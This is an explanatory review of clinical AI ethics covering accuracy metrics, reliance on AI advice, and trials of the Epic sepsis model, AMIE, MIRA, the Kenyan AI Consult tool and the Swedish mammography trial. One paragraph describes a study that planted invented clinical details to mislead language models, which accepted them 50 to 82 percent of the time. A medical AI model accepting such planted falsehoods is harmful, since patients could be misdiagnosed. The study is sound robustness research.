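# Accuracy, reliance and the proper role of AI in clinical care

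## Clinical AI and the ethical questions asked of it

Clinical artificial intelligence (clinical AI) is software, built with machine learning, that informs or makes decisions about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from many past cases rather than having people write them. Ethical writing in the late 2010s dealt largely with the software's mistakes and whether it makes more of them for some groups of patients than for others. Since 2025, several writers have instead asked how much doctors and patients should rely on it, and how much of medicine it should do.

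### The main kinds of system

An image reader is a program that examines a scan, photograph or slide and marks what it finds. A radiologist may use one when reading a woman's routine mammogram. The cardiologist Eric Topol considers this medicine's largest gain from AI so far. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites a trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with the software found about 30 percent more cancers than radiologists without it.

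Risk scores use a patient's record to estimate the probability of a future event. A hospital might run one overnight so that the morning nurse can see which patients on the ward are most likely to get worse. Other scores cover much longer periods. Delphi-2M forecasts which diseases a person will develop over twenty years, and when. Its makers built and tested it on the records of 400,000 people in Britain and nearly two million in Denmark.

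A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text and answers questions in writing. A doctor can type in a patient's symptoms and test results and get a list of possible diagnoses. This is already ordinary practice in the United States, where 40 percent of physicians use one such tool, Open Evidence, according to *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. Patients also use the technology without a clinician, as when a parent asks ChatGPT at night whether a child's rash can wait until morning.

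Some systems act without a clinician reviewing each decision. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, gives insulin dosing instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the target and limits beforehand, and the software sends instructions within those limits directly to the patient. It may also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose. If a hospital stops having a radiologist check an image reader's findings, the same software becomes a system that acts without review. Programs that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes are a borderline case because they record decisions rather than make them, but the Hastings Center warns that a draft note can nudge a doctor towards one diagnosis.

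### Measures of accuracy

Suppose an AI image reader checks retinal photographs of 1,000 people with diabetes for eye disease. To measure its accuracy, investigators compare its results with a reference standard, the method they accept as showing who really has the disease. Here, the reference standard is the joint verdict of three eye specialists, who find disease in 100 of the 1,000 people.

| | Disease (100 people) | No disease (900 people) |
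|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 90 | 90 |
| Program clears | 10 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 810 of 900, also 90 percent. Neither figure is very useful alone, because a program could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everybody or perfect specificity by clearing everybody. A program that cleared everybody would also be right about 900 people in 1,000, the same overall score as the program in the table.

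The chance that a flagged person has the disease also depends on how common the disease is. In the table, the program flags 180 people, and half of them are healthy. In a town where only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same program would flag 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only one flag in twelve would be right, even though the program's sensitivity and specificity are the same.

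The reference standard can itself be wrong. Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018), in *Machine learning in medicine*, give the example of schizophrenia, which American doctors have long overdiagnosed in African Americans. If developers train and test a program on such diagnoses, it will score well while repeating the doctors' error.

Accuracy figures come from several kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with agreed answers, which anyone can use to compare systems. A simulated case is an invented patient, written down or played by an actor. Topol describes a study with 150 such scenarios in which AI did better than specialists on 30 of 32 tasks, but he adds that the study does not represent real practice. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to care with or without the software. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike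 in other respects, the researchers can attribute a difference in results to the software.

Even a good trial may measure the wrong thing. A process measure records what was done, such as a correct diagnosis, and an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. One can improve without the other. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

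### Accuracy, reliance and the division of work

Arguments about clinical AI often conflate three questions: whether the system is right often enough, how far people should rely on it (that is, let its output determine what they decide or do), and what part of care it should perform. Answering the first does not settle the other two, and the eye-screening program can illustrate why.

Suppose a small-town clinic buys the program. The clinic's doctor has been reading these photographs herself for years. Tested on the same 1,000 people, she finds 80 of the 100 with disease, while the program finds 90. Both correctly clear 810 of the 900 healthy people. The program is therefore more accurate, and nobody at the clinic disputes this.

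Suppose the program clears a patient, but the doctor, looking at the same photograph, thinks she sees a small bleed. The program's better average seems to favour following it, but she also needs to know whether she and the program miss the same people, which their sensitivity and specificity figures don't show. Of 100 people with the disease, the program misses ten and she misses twenty. If she catches all ten that the program misses, the clinic could find all 100 by referring anyone whom either of them flags, though with more false alarms. If she misses those ten too, then each time she overrules a "clear" she sends a healthy person to a needless appointment, and the clinic would do better to follow the program.

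Suppose the clinic learns that the doctor's readings add nothing, so she should follow the program every time. The clinic still has to decide what the program's job is. The program could sort photographs for her to confirm, send results to patients itself, or also book their treatment. Someone has to tell a frightened man that he may lose his sight, and find out whether he can travel to the city every month for injections. Someone also has to answer for the ten people in 100 whose disease the program misses. The clinic may also want the doctor to keep reading some of the photographs, so that she is still able to when the software breaks down. These decisions and duties would remain even if the program found 99 cases in 100 instead of 90. Gupta's article makes the same point about treatment generally, arguing that automating the diagnosis cannot settle whether a patient can afford the treatment,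 can tolerate it or even wants it.

The questions of whether to rely on a program and what role to give it stay open only if the program is accurate. If this one had found 30 cases in 100, the clinic would have had no reason to rely on it and should not have given it a role. There is therefore reason to expect both questions to become more pressing as systems improve.

Reliance can also change the division of work without anyone deciding that it should. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish decision support, where the clinician weighs a recommendation, from decision substitution, where the recommendation becomes the decision. They argue that clinicians under pressure to see more patients may use a product as a substitute even if it was sold as support. They also regard a program as substitution, whatever its label, if it is too complex for any doctor to check its reasoning in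 the time available. If the doctor in the clinic officially reads every photograph but has stopped disagreeing with the program, the program is doing the screening.

### How far the debate has moved

The literature gives a fair amount of support to the claim that ethical concern has moved from accuracy to reliance and the division of work. In March 2018, *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care* (Char, Shah and Magnus, 2018) began its list of ethical challenges with bias. It cited attempts to use data from the Framingham Heart Study to predict heart disease in nonwhite populations, which overestimated the risk in some cases and underestimated it in others. That November, Vayena and colleagues sorted the field's concerns under data protection, fairness and transparency. A month later, *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar and Hardt, 2018) warned that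 models trained on historical records may perpetuate the inequities in those records. It also granted that machine learning sometimes performs at a superhuman level, so the concern about fairness did not depend on believing that the software performed poorly overall.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, began with the many reports of algorithms outperforming clinicians. They argued that using such algorithms still involves trade-offs, both in what clinicians can know and in what they ought to do.

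By 2025 and 2026, writers were addressing newer questions about reliance on AI and its proper role in care. Janhonen and colleagues devoted a paper to complacency among clinicians who use AI. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) described a field shifting its attention from AI's performance to the people who use it. In an undated briefing, the Hastings Center acknowledges that bias and error may diminish as data and models improve, but argues that some areas of care should still remain human, because clinicians need to keep certain skills or because patients need something only a person can give. Gupta asked the most blunt question in 2026, "How much care should AI be allowed to perform?", after an article in the medical journal JAMA predicted that autonomous AI may eventually outperform doctors on some cognitive tasks.

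These statements are selected, though, and a count of the literature shows a less clear pattern. *The evolving literature on the ethics of artificial intelligence for healthcare* (Wang, Federman and colleagues, 2025) examined 309 papers published from 2020 to 2024. Bias was the most common ethical topic, appearing in 62.5 percent of the papers, and reliability and accuracy led the legal and policy topics at 51.5 percent. The share of papers discussing bias fell from 2020 through 2022 and then rose again, and 58 of the 87 papers from 2024 discussed it. Accountability and autonomy became more common topics in 2024, but so did transparency, justice and privacy. The review shows that ethicists were still writing about accuracy and bias up to December 2024, when its search ended. It is a limited test of the claim, because most of the statements above came later and its list of topics doesn't include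 reliance, so it could not have shown a rise in attention to it.

The early papers also touched on the newer questions. Char and colleagues noted in 2018 that companies were already designing algorithms to work independently of physicians, and they feared that the health system's pooled data would gain an authority nobody had intended. Vayena and colleagues briefly expressed concern that reliance on automated tools would leave doctors and patients with less to talk about.

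### Older work on reliance

Outside medicine the study of reliance is decades older. Wong and colleagues trace the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out a vocabulary that researchers still use. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator stops monitoring properly or lets the machine's output bias a decision. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They found that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In the low-risk town's eye-screening program, for example, a doctor who finds that eleven of every twelve flags are wrong will soon stop looking at all of them, including the correct one.

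Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. This is close to the present question of which parts of care AI should perform. They also remarked that technical issues dominated most writing on automation. The same could be said of much of the medical literature twenty years later.

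*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still have no time to switch it on. A survey in which doctors report trusting an AI system therefore does not establish that they follow its advice, or that they do so at the right moments.

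This account centers on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See illustrate overtrust, which exceeds the system's capability, with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate distrust, which falls short of the system's capability, with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They also describe trust as having good resolution when it rises and falls with the system's capability, and as specific when it attaches to particular functions rather than the whole machine. If the eye-screening program fails on blurred photographs, a doctor with well-calibrated trust would rely on it less for those than for sharp ones.

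Medicine had its own cases of too little and too much reliance on software well before the present systems. Wong and colleagues cite the drug-safety warnings that doctors override because so many are irrelevant, and the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily. So the change since 2018 is one of emphasis, and it comes largely from the wider range of tasks software can do. The decision aids of the 1990s checked prescriptions for dangerous combinations or worked out doses by fixed rules, and they often needed a person to decide unusual cases. People could rely on such a tool too much or too little, but there was little point in asking whether it should take over the consultation.

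## Accuracy: what the first critiques claimed and what accurate systems leave open

The early complaints about mistakes and bias can be called the accuracy critique. The best-known evidence for it concerns two American programs, one that warned of a deadly complication and one that selected patients for extra help. Researchers published their findings on both after hospitals had already used the software on very large numbers of people.

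### A sepsis alarm and a measure of need

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances of surviving it. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in a large share of US hospitals, supplied those hospitals with a model that recalculated each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 past stays at their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the alert level the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Doctors gave timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 correctly flagged cases, so even the correct flags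 were often unnecessary.

Risk scores are often judged by the probability that they rank a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had told customers to expect between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. Part of the gap probably came from the definition of sepsis, because Epic had built the model around billing codes while the Michigan team applied clinical criteria. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital before testing it. That may be fair, but it implies that the advertised accuracy would not carry over to a new hospital without further work. A program's measured accuracy depends on the patients and the definition of disease used in the test.

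The other program did what its makers designed it to do. US health systems used it to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with how ill the patients were. Among those who scored high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients, so a Black patient had to be a good deal sicker to get the same help.

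The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But at the same level of illness, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients, so a forecast that was correct about spending for both groups understated Black patients' needs. If automatic referrals had been based on how sick patients were, the Black share would have risen from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

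A vendor could fix the problem the Michigan study found by building a better model. The problem Obermeyer and colleagues found was the choice of cost as the target. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have helped the Black patients the algorithm passed over, and no test of accuracy against that target would have revealed the problem.

### Language models against physicians

Each program did one narrow job. The recent claims of high accuracy are about language models given a whole diagnostic problem, often with physicians attempting the same cases.

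Google trained AMIE, a language model, for medical conversation, partly by having it play both doctor and patient in simulated consultations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested it with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. In each, the actor consulted AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order, without knowing which was which. AMIE's top diagnosis was right in 78 percent of scenarios and the physicians' in 66 percent, according to the figures collected in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine. AMIE was compared with 20 primary care physicians, and specialists were the judges, although Topol describes the study as AI outdoing specialists on 30 of 32 tasks.

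To find out where the advantage came from, the team also gave AMIE transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked for a diagnosis. AMIE did about as well with these as with its own conversations, and better than the physicians who had asked the questions. So it was roughly their equal at drawing information out of a patient and better at interpreting it.

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a preprint led from Harvard and its teaching hospitals, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. Five of the experiments used written cases, most of which physicians had attempted in earlier studies. On five cases about managing a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 86 percent, compared with 34 percent for physicians using conventional resources.

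The remaining experiment used the records of 79 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using what the record contained at triage, after the first doctor's assessment and on admission. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who or what had written them, and usually could not tell. At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8 percent of cases, against 54.4 and 48.1 percent for the two physicians. On admission, when the records contained more information, the figures were 79.7 percent for o1 and 75.9 and 68.4 percent for the physicians.

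The preprint's results do not support its claim of superhuman performance in every experiment. The model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. On six diagnostic cases, its lead of about 20 points over physicians fell just short of statistical significance. The version published in Science in 2026 dropped "superhuman" from its title. That version has 76 emergency cases, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives its triage figures as 67.1 percent against 55.3, a difference of nine patients.

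MIRA goes further than either, because it acts as well as answers questions. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a mock hospital record system, where it could question a simulated patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and schedule operations. The cases came from real emergency admissions, and a second language model played the patient using the history in the notes. Across 311 cases, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent for four board-certified physicians using the same record system and 71.1 percent for a group of mostly doctors still in training. MIRA also followed treatment guidelines more often than the physicians did. A physician who checked its prescriptions for 56 patients found no dangerous drug interactions and no conflicts with patients' allergies.

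Published comparisons lag behind the technology. The MIRA paper came out in June 2026, but the agent ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024. Later versions of AMIE, built on Google's Gemini models, have kept their lead in harder tests. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a test in which actors returned for three visits, so the plan had to change as new information arrived. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that graders found 95 percent of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate overall, compared with 72 percent of the physicians'. Current models would probably score higher. How much more a hospital could learn from a higher score depends on what these tests leave out.

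### The case that accuracy is still in dispute

One can accept all of these figures and still think that ethicists have turned away from accuracy too soon. The figures all come from cases that somebody selected or wrote, and the selection tends to exclude the kinds of patients on whom a system is most likely to fail.

In the AMIE study, only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed around patients with no new disease of concern. Most of the work in primary care is establishing that nothing serious is wrong, so a system's flags there may be mostly false alarms, like those of the eye-screening program in the low-risk town. MIRA was tested only on patients with one of eight conditions. Its makers also kept only admissions where the emergency department's diagnosis matched the one at discharge, which left out patients whom the first doctors had misdiagnosed. This was a sensible way to ensure that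 the first day's information was enough to reach the diagnosis, but doctors on an actual night shift have no such assurance.

The physicians may also have performed below their usual standard. Those who competed with AMIE were not used to consulting by live text chat. Those who competed with MIRA had to pick blood tests one at a time from a list of 246, without the ready-made panels that hospitals use. They ordered 28 percent of the tests in the original records, while MIRA ordered 51 percent. Choosing from a long list doesn't tire a program, so the ordering software may account for part of MIRA's lead.

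The Michigan lesson about transfer also applies here. MIRA's cases come from a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied the emergency cases for o1, so two of the most-quoted results in the field rest on one hospital's records. Ferber and colleagues can't rule out that the underlying models were trained on some of these records, and they suggest treating their figures as a possible upper bound.

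There is little evidence about errors in particular groups of patients. AMIE did worse in simulations with patients who had low English literacy, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol had limited ability to detect unfairness. For MIRA, the researchers reran 80 cases after changing one thing about the patient, such as sex, language or level of anxiety. Accuracy fell by ten percentage points when they changed the patient's sex. The fall was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for running six such tests, and they concluded that the agent was stable. That conclusion is generous, because with only 80 cases a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, and ten points is about the size of MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians.

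Averages also don't show how a system fails. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a benchmark called NOHARM, which tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and a model's scores on existing benchmarks were only a moderate guide to its safety. The comment also warns that a system with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still do poorly when it has to revise a conclusion because new information conflicts with the old.

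Models have made stranger errors when researchers deliberately tried to mislead them. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*, wrote 300 short cases and planted one invented detail in each, such as a blood test that does not exist. Six models accepted the invention and elaborated on it between 50 and 82 percent of the time. A doctor would probably ask what the test was. Telling the models to be careful lowered the average from 66 to 44 percent, which is still very high. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But a clinician would not think to look for this kind of error, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have found it.

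Doctors make mistakes too, and physicians who sat the same tests as AMIE, o1 and MIRA did worse. If tidy written cases inflate the systems' scores, they presumably inflate the doctors' scores as well, and the o1 emergency experiment used untidy records from real patients. The results now consistently count against the claim that the best systems are less accurate than physicians at diagnosis from written information. They don't establish how accurate a given system will be on the next thousand patients in a given clinic, some of whom will have nothing wrong with them and some of whom will describe their symptoms badly. A doctor in the room also has evidence that no text-based test includes, such as the patient's colour and the feel of an abdomen. Thomas Buckley, one of the lead researchers on the o1 study, said in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains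 critical* that the models are still very far from reproducing everything that goes into a physician's reasoning. He wants the results to lead to clinical trials.

In 2018 a critic could say that the software was often wrong. The stronger criticism now is a narrower one, that hospitals do not know where or for whom it will be wrong, and that high average accuracy gives them a reason to stop checking.

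### From a correct diagnosis to a healthier patient

A hospital could be completely confident in a system's diagnoses and still not know whether its patients did better with the system. The distinction between process and outcome goes back to Avedis Donabedian, a physician who founded much of the modern study of healthcare quality. In 1966 he proposed assessing care by structure, process and outcome, where structure means what a clinic has, such as staff and equipment. For a clinic that screens for diabetic eye disease, owning the software is structure, finding the disease is process, and whether people keep their sight is the outcome.

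Process measures are attractive because they are available quickly and reflect what the clinician did, whereas outcomes may take years and depend on much else. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* argues that medicine has learned to be wary of them, because hospitals spent decades improving their scores on measurable steps and some of those steps turned out to have little to do with whether patients recovered. Ranji was replying to a JAMA commentary by Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, which predicted that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians. He points out that many of the studies behind such predictions measure single steps, such as choosing tests, making a diagnosis or following a guideline, often with simulated patients. The studies of AMIE, o1 and MIRA are all of this kind.

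A better diagnosis can fail to help the patient for several reasons. Suppose a program corrects the diagnosis of 60 of every 1,000 people who visit a clinic, and the clinician acts on the correction for 40 of them. Thirty of those 40 would have recovered anyway, as is common in primary care. Of the ten who need the right treatment, six can afford it and take it, and it works for four. The clinic's diagnoses have improved markedly, but only four people in 1,000 are better off. That benefit is worth having if the program is cheap, but it is very hard to detect in a trial.

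Ranji's warning applies more strongly to some measures than to others. Finding more cases of a condition is good evidence of benefit when earlier trials have shown that treating it saves lives and doctors reliably treat it once they find it. It is weaker evidence when most patients recover anyway or the diagnosis doesn't change what the clinician does. Two large trials of clinical AI differ in how strongly their measures indicate benefit.

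### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. Its program, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, told WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) about a four-month-old boy she thought had a cold. A yellow signal prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a sound that led to a diagnosis of a congenital heart defect. She thinks she would otherwise have sent him home.

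An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits. Javaid Iqbal Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that diagnostic errors fell by 16 percent and treatment errors by 13 percent, with no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. The randomised trial was designed to measure the effect on patients properly.

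In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the program. They analysed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient belonged to. Failure meant that the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

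In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the program had 74 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the program, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

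WEMU reported this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader would hardly guess that the AI group had slightly more failures. The two figures can both be right, because the trial randomised officers rather than patients and the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 percent of the AI group and only 9 percent of the comparison group. An invented example with two clinics shows how that can reverse a result:

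| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 in 400 (1.0%) | 13 in 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both together | 34 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 in 1,400 (2.1%) |

The program does better in each clinic but worse overall only because more of its patients attended the clinic where failure was common. Adjustment is the right response, and the investigators' primary analysis adjusted for clinic and officer. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence than one that shows in the raw counts. The estimates favoured the program in 14 of the 16 clinics, but they came from a statistical model that pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so they are not 14 independent successes.

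Several explanations fit the result. The investigators stress the trial's small size. They planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which was a lot to expect from a tool whose advice clinicians could ignore. Their best estimate of the effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at the global health organisation PATH, which sponsored the trial, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

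The officers may also have failed to use good advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in about a fifth of these visits and ignored it in nearly a quarter. In 72 percent of the visits, the panel thought the officer's decision about the advice was unjustified. If this explains the program's limited benefit, the program could help more if officers used its advice better.

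The program may, however, have improved the notes more than the care. It pointed out what was missing from officers' notes, and they could copy its suggestions into the record that the panel later graded. The groups barely differed on measures closer to treatment, and officers with the program were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, which suggests some change in what officers did and was more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

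Agweyu and colleagues offer further reasons why a real benefit might not have shown. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so it had less room to improve than many clinics. Officers in the same building may have shared what they learned from the program. Fourteen days is also too short to see the effects of changes such as better blood pressure control. And the program may have little effect on how patients fare, because most people who visit a primary care clinic with a fever get better whatever the officer writes down.

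The trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely but leaves a modest one possible, which at 4 cents a visit could well justify the program. It therefore does not quite support the second half of Ranji's summary, "The process improved, but the outcome did not." Nor does it establish that the program is safe in rare emergencies, because the 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other are too few to compare. It does show that better notes are not proof that patients were better off. Agweyu and colleagues leave open which outcome would suit a general-purpose adviser, since measures tied to one disease miss most of what it does and deaths are too rare to serve as a measure.

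### The Swedish mammography trial

Process measures are a much more reliable guide to patient outcomes in breast screening, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find and have long experience of what early treatment achieves. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with the help of AI. The software scored each examination for risk, sent most to a single radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

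The investigators published their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the first analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the investigators presented it as evidence that detection had not fallen. The later figures were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, the increase of about 30 percent that Topol cites. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

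Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman, and finding one (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary surgery and worry. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Screening missed these cancers, and they tend to be more aggressive.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse than screening without it by more than a set margin, here 20 percent. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The upper limit was just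 inside the margin, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. But the rise in sensitivity partly reflects the extra detections. Interval cancers count as misses, so sensitivity with AI is 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 out of a total of 7.95 (6.4 plus 1.55 interval cancers), or 80.5 percent. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent, even if every extra cancer detected was harmless.

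The benefit is also in doubt because AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers, then, probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have turned up at a later round, when they might have been harder to treat, and some perhaps never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers point to a genuine benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, since doctors want to catch such cancers early, but some small tumours that have not spread might never have done so.

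MASAI nevertheless makes a stronger case for adoption than the Kenyan trial does. AI-supported screening can be useful without proof that women live longer, because it does no worse on missed cancers and saves nearly half the reading work, which frees radiologists for other patients. The Kenyan program saved no time, so the case for it depended on patients doing better.

A more accurate AI program might not reduce interval cancers further. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two releases of one mammography program on past examinations. The newer release gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1 percent with the older one. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5 percent with the newer release and 45.0 percent with the older one.

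## Reliance: following an AI system too much or too little

Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often failed to act on sound advice from the program. In other experiments, clinicians have accepted wrong advice. A hospital that buys an accurate program therefore also needs to know how its staff will respond to the program's advice.

### Reliance, trust, use and dependence

Relying on a system means letting its output determine a decision, which is different from just using it. The doctor with the eye-screening program can check its result every day and still decide as she would have without it. She can also rely on the program without trusting it, if the waiting room is full and she has no time to study the photographs herself. She depends on it if she has lost the skill to do the job properly without it.

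Experiments support Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports one in which people who expressed more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often. But differences in stated trust explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from emergency and intensive care. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44 percent said they would for a critically ill one. They might therefore check the advice more carefully when a patient is sicker. But they would also have less time to check it, so they might follow the AI more often for critically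 ill patients despite their lower stated trust.

### Why agreement does not show reliance

Counting how often a clinician's decision matches the system's is a poor way to measure reliance, because two competent readers of the same photograph will usually agree anyway. If a doctor and the system both clear a patient, the doctor may have copied the system, or she may have looked carefully and reached the same conclusion. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore hold that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first judgement and the advice agree.

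Suppose a clinician and an AI system each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the clinician is right in 800 and the AI in 900. Their errors are independent, which means the AI is right equally often whether the clinician is right or wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Clinician wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

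The clinician and the AI agree in 740 of the 1,000 cases, so a clinician who never looked at the AI's answers would still match them 74 percent of the time. Only the other 260 cases can show whether she relies on the AI. Each case is a yes-or-no question, so one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. The AI is right in 180 of these cases and the clinician in 80.

The 20 cases in which both are wrong are dangerous because nothing prompts a second look. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. It is also optimistic to assume that the doctor's and the program's errors are independent, since a blurred photograph may mislead both. If each were just as accurate overall but they shared 60 errors instead of 20, they would disagree in only 180 cases, and their agreement would be weaker evidence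 that they were right.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

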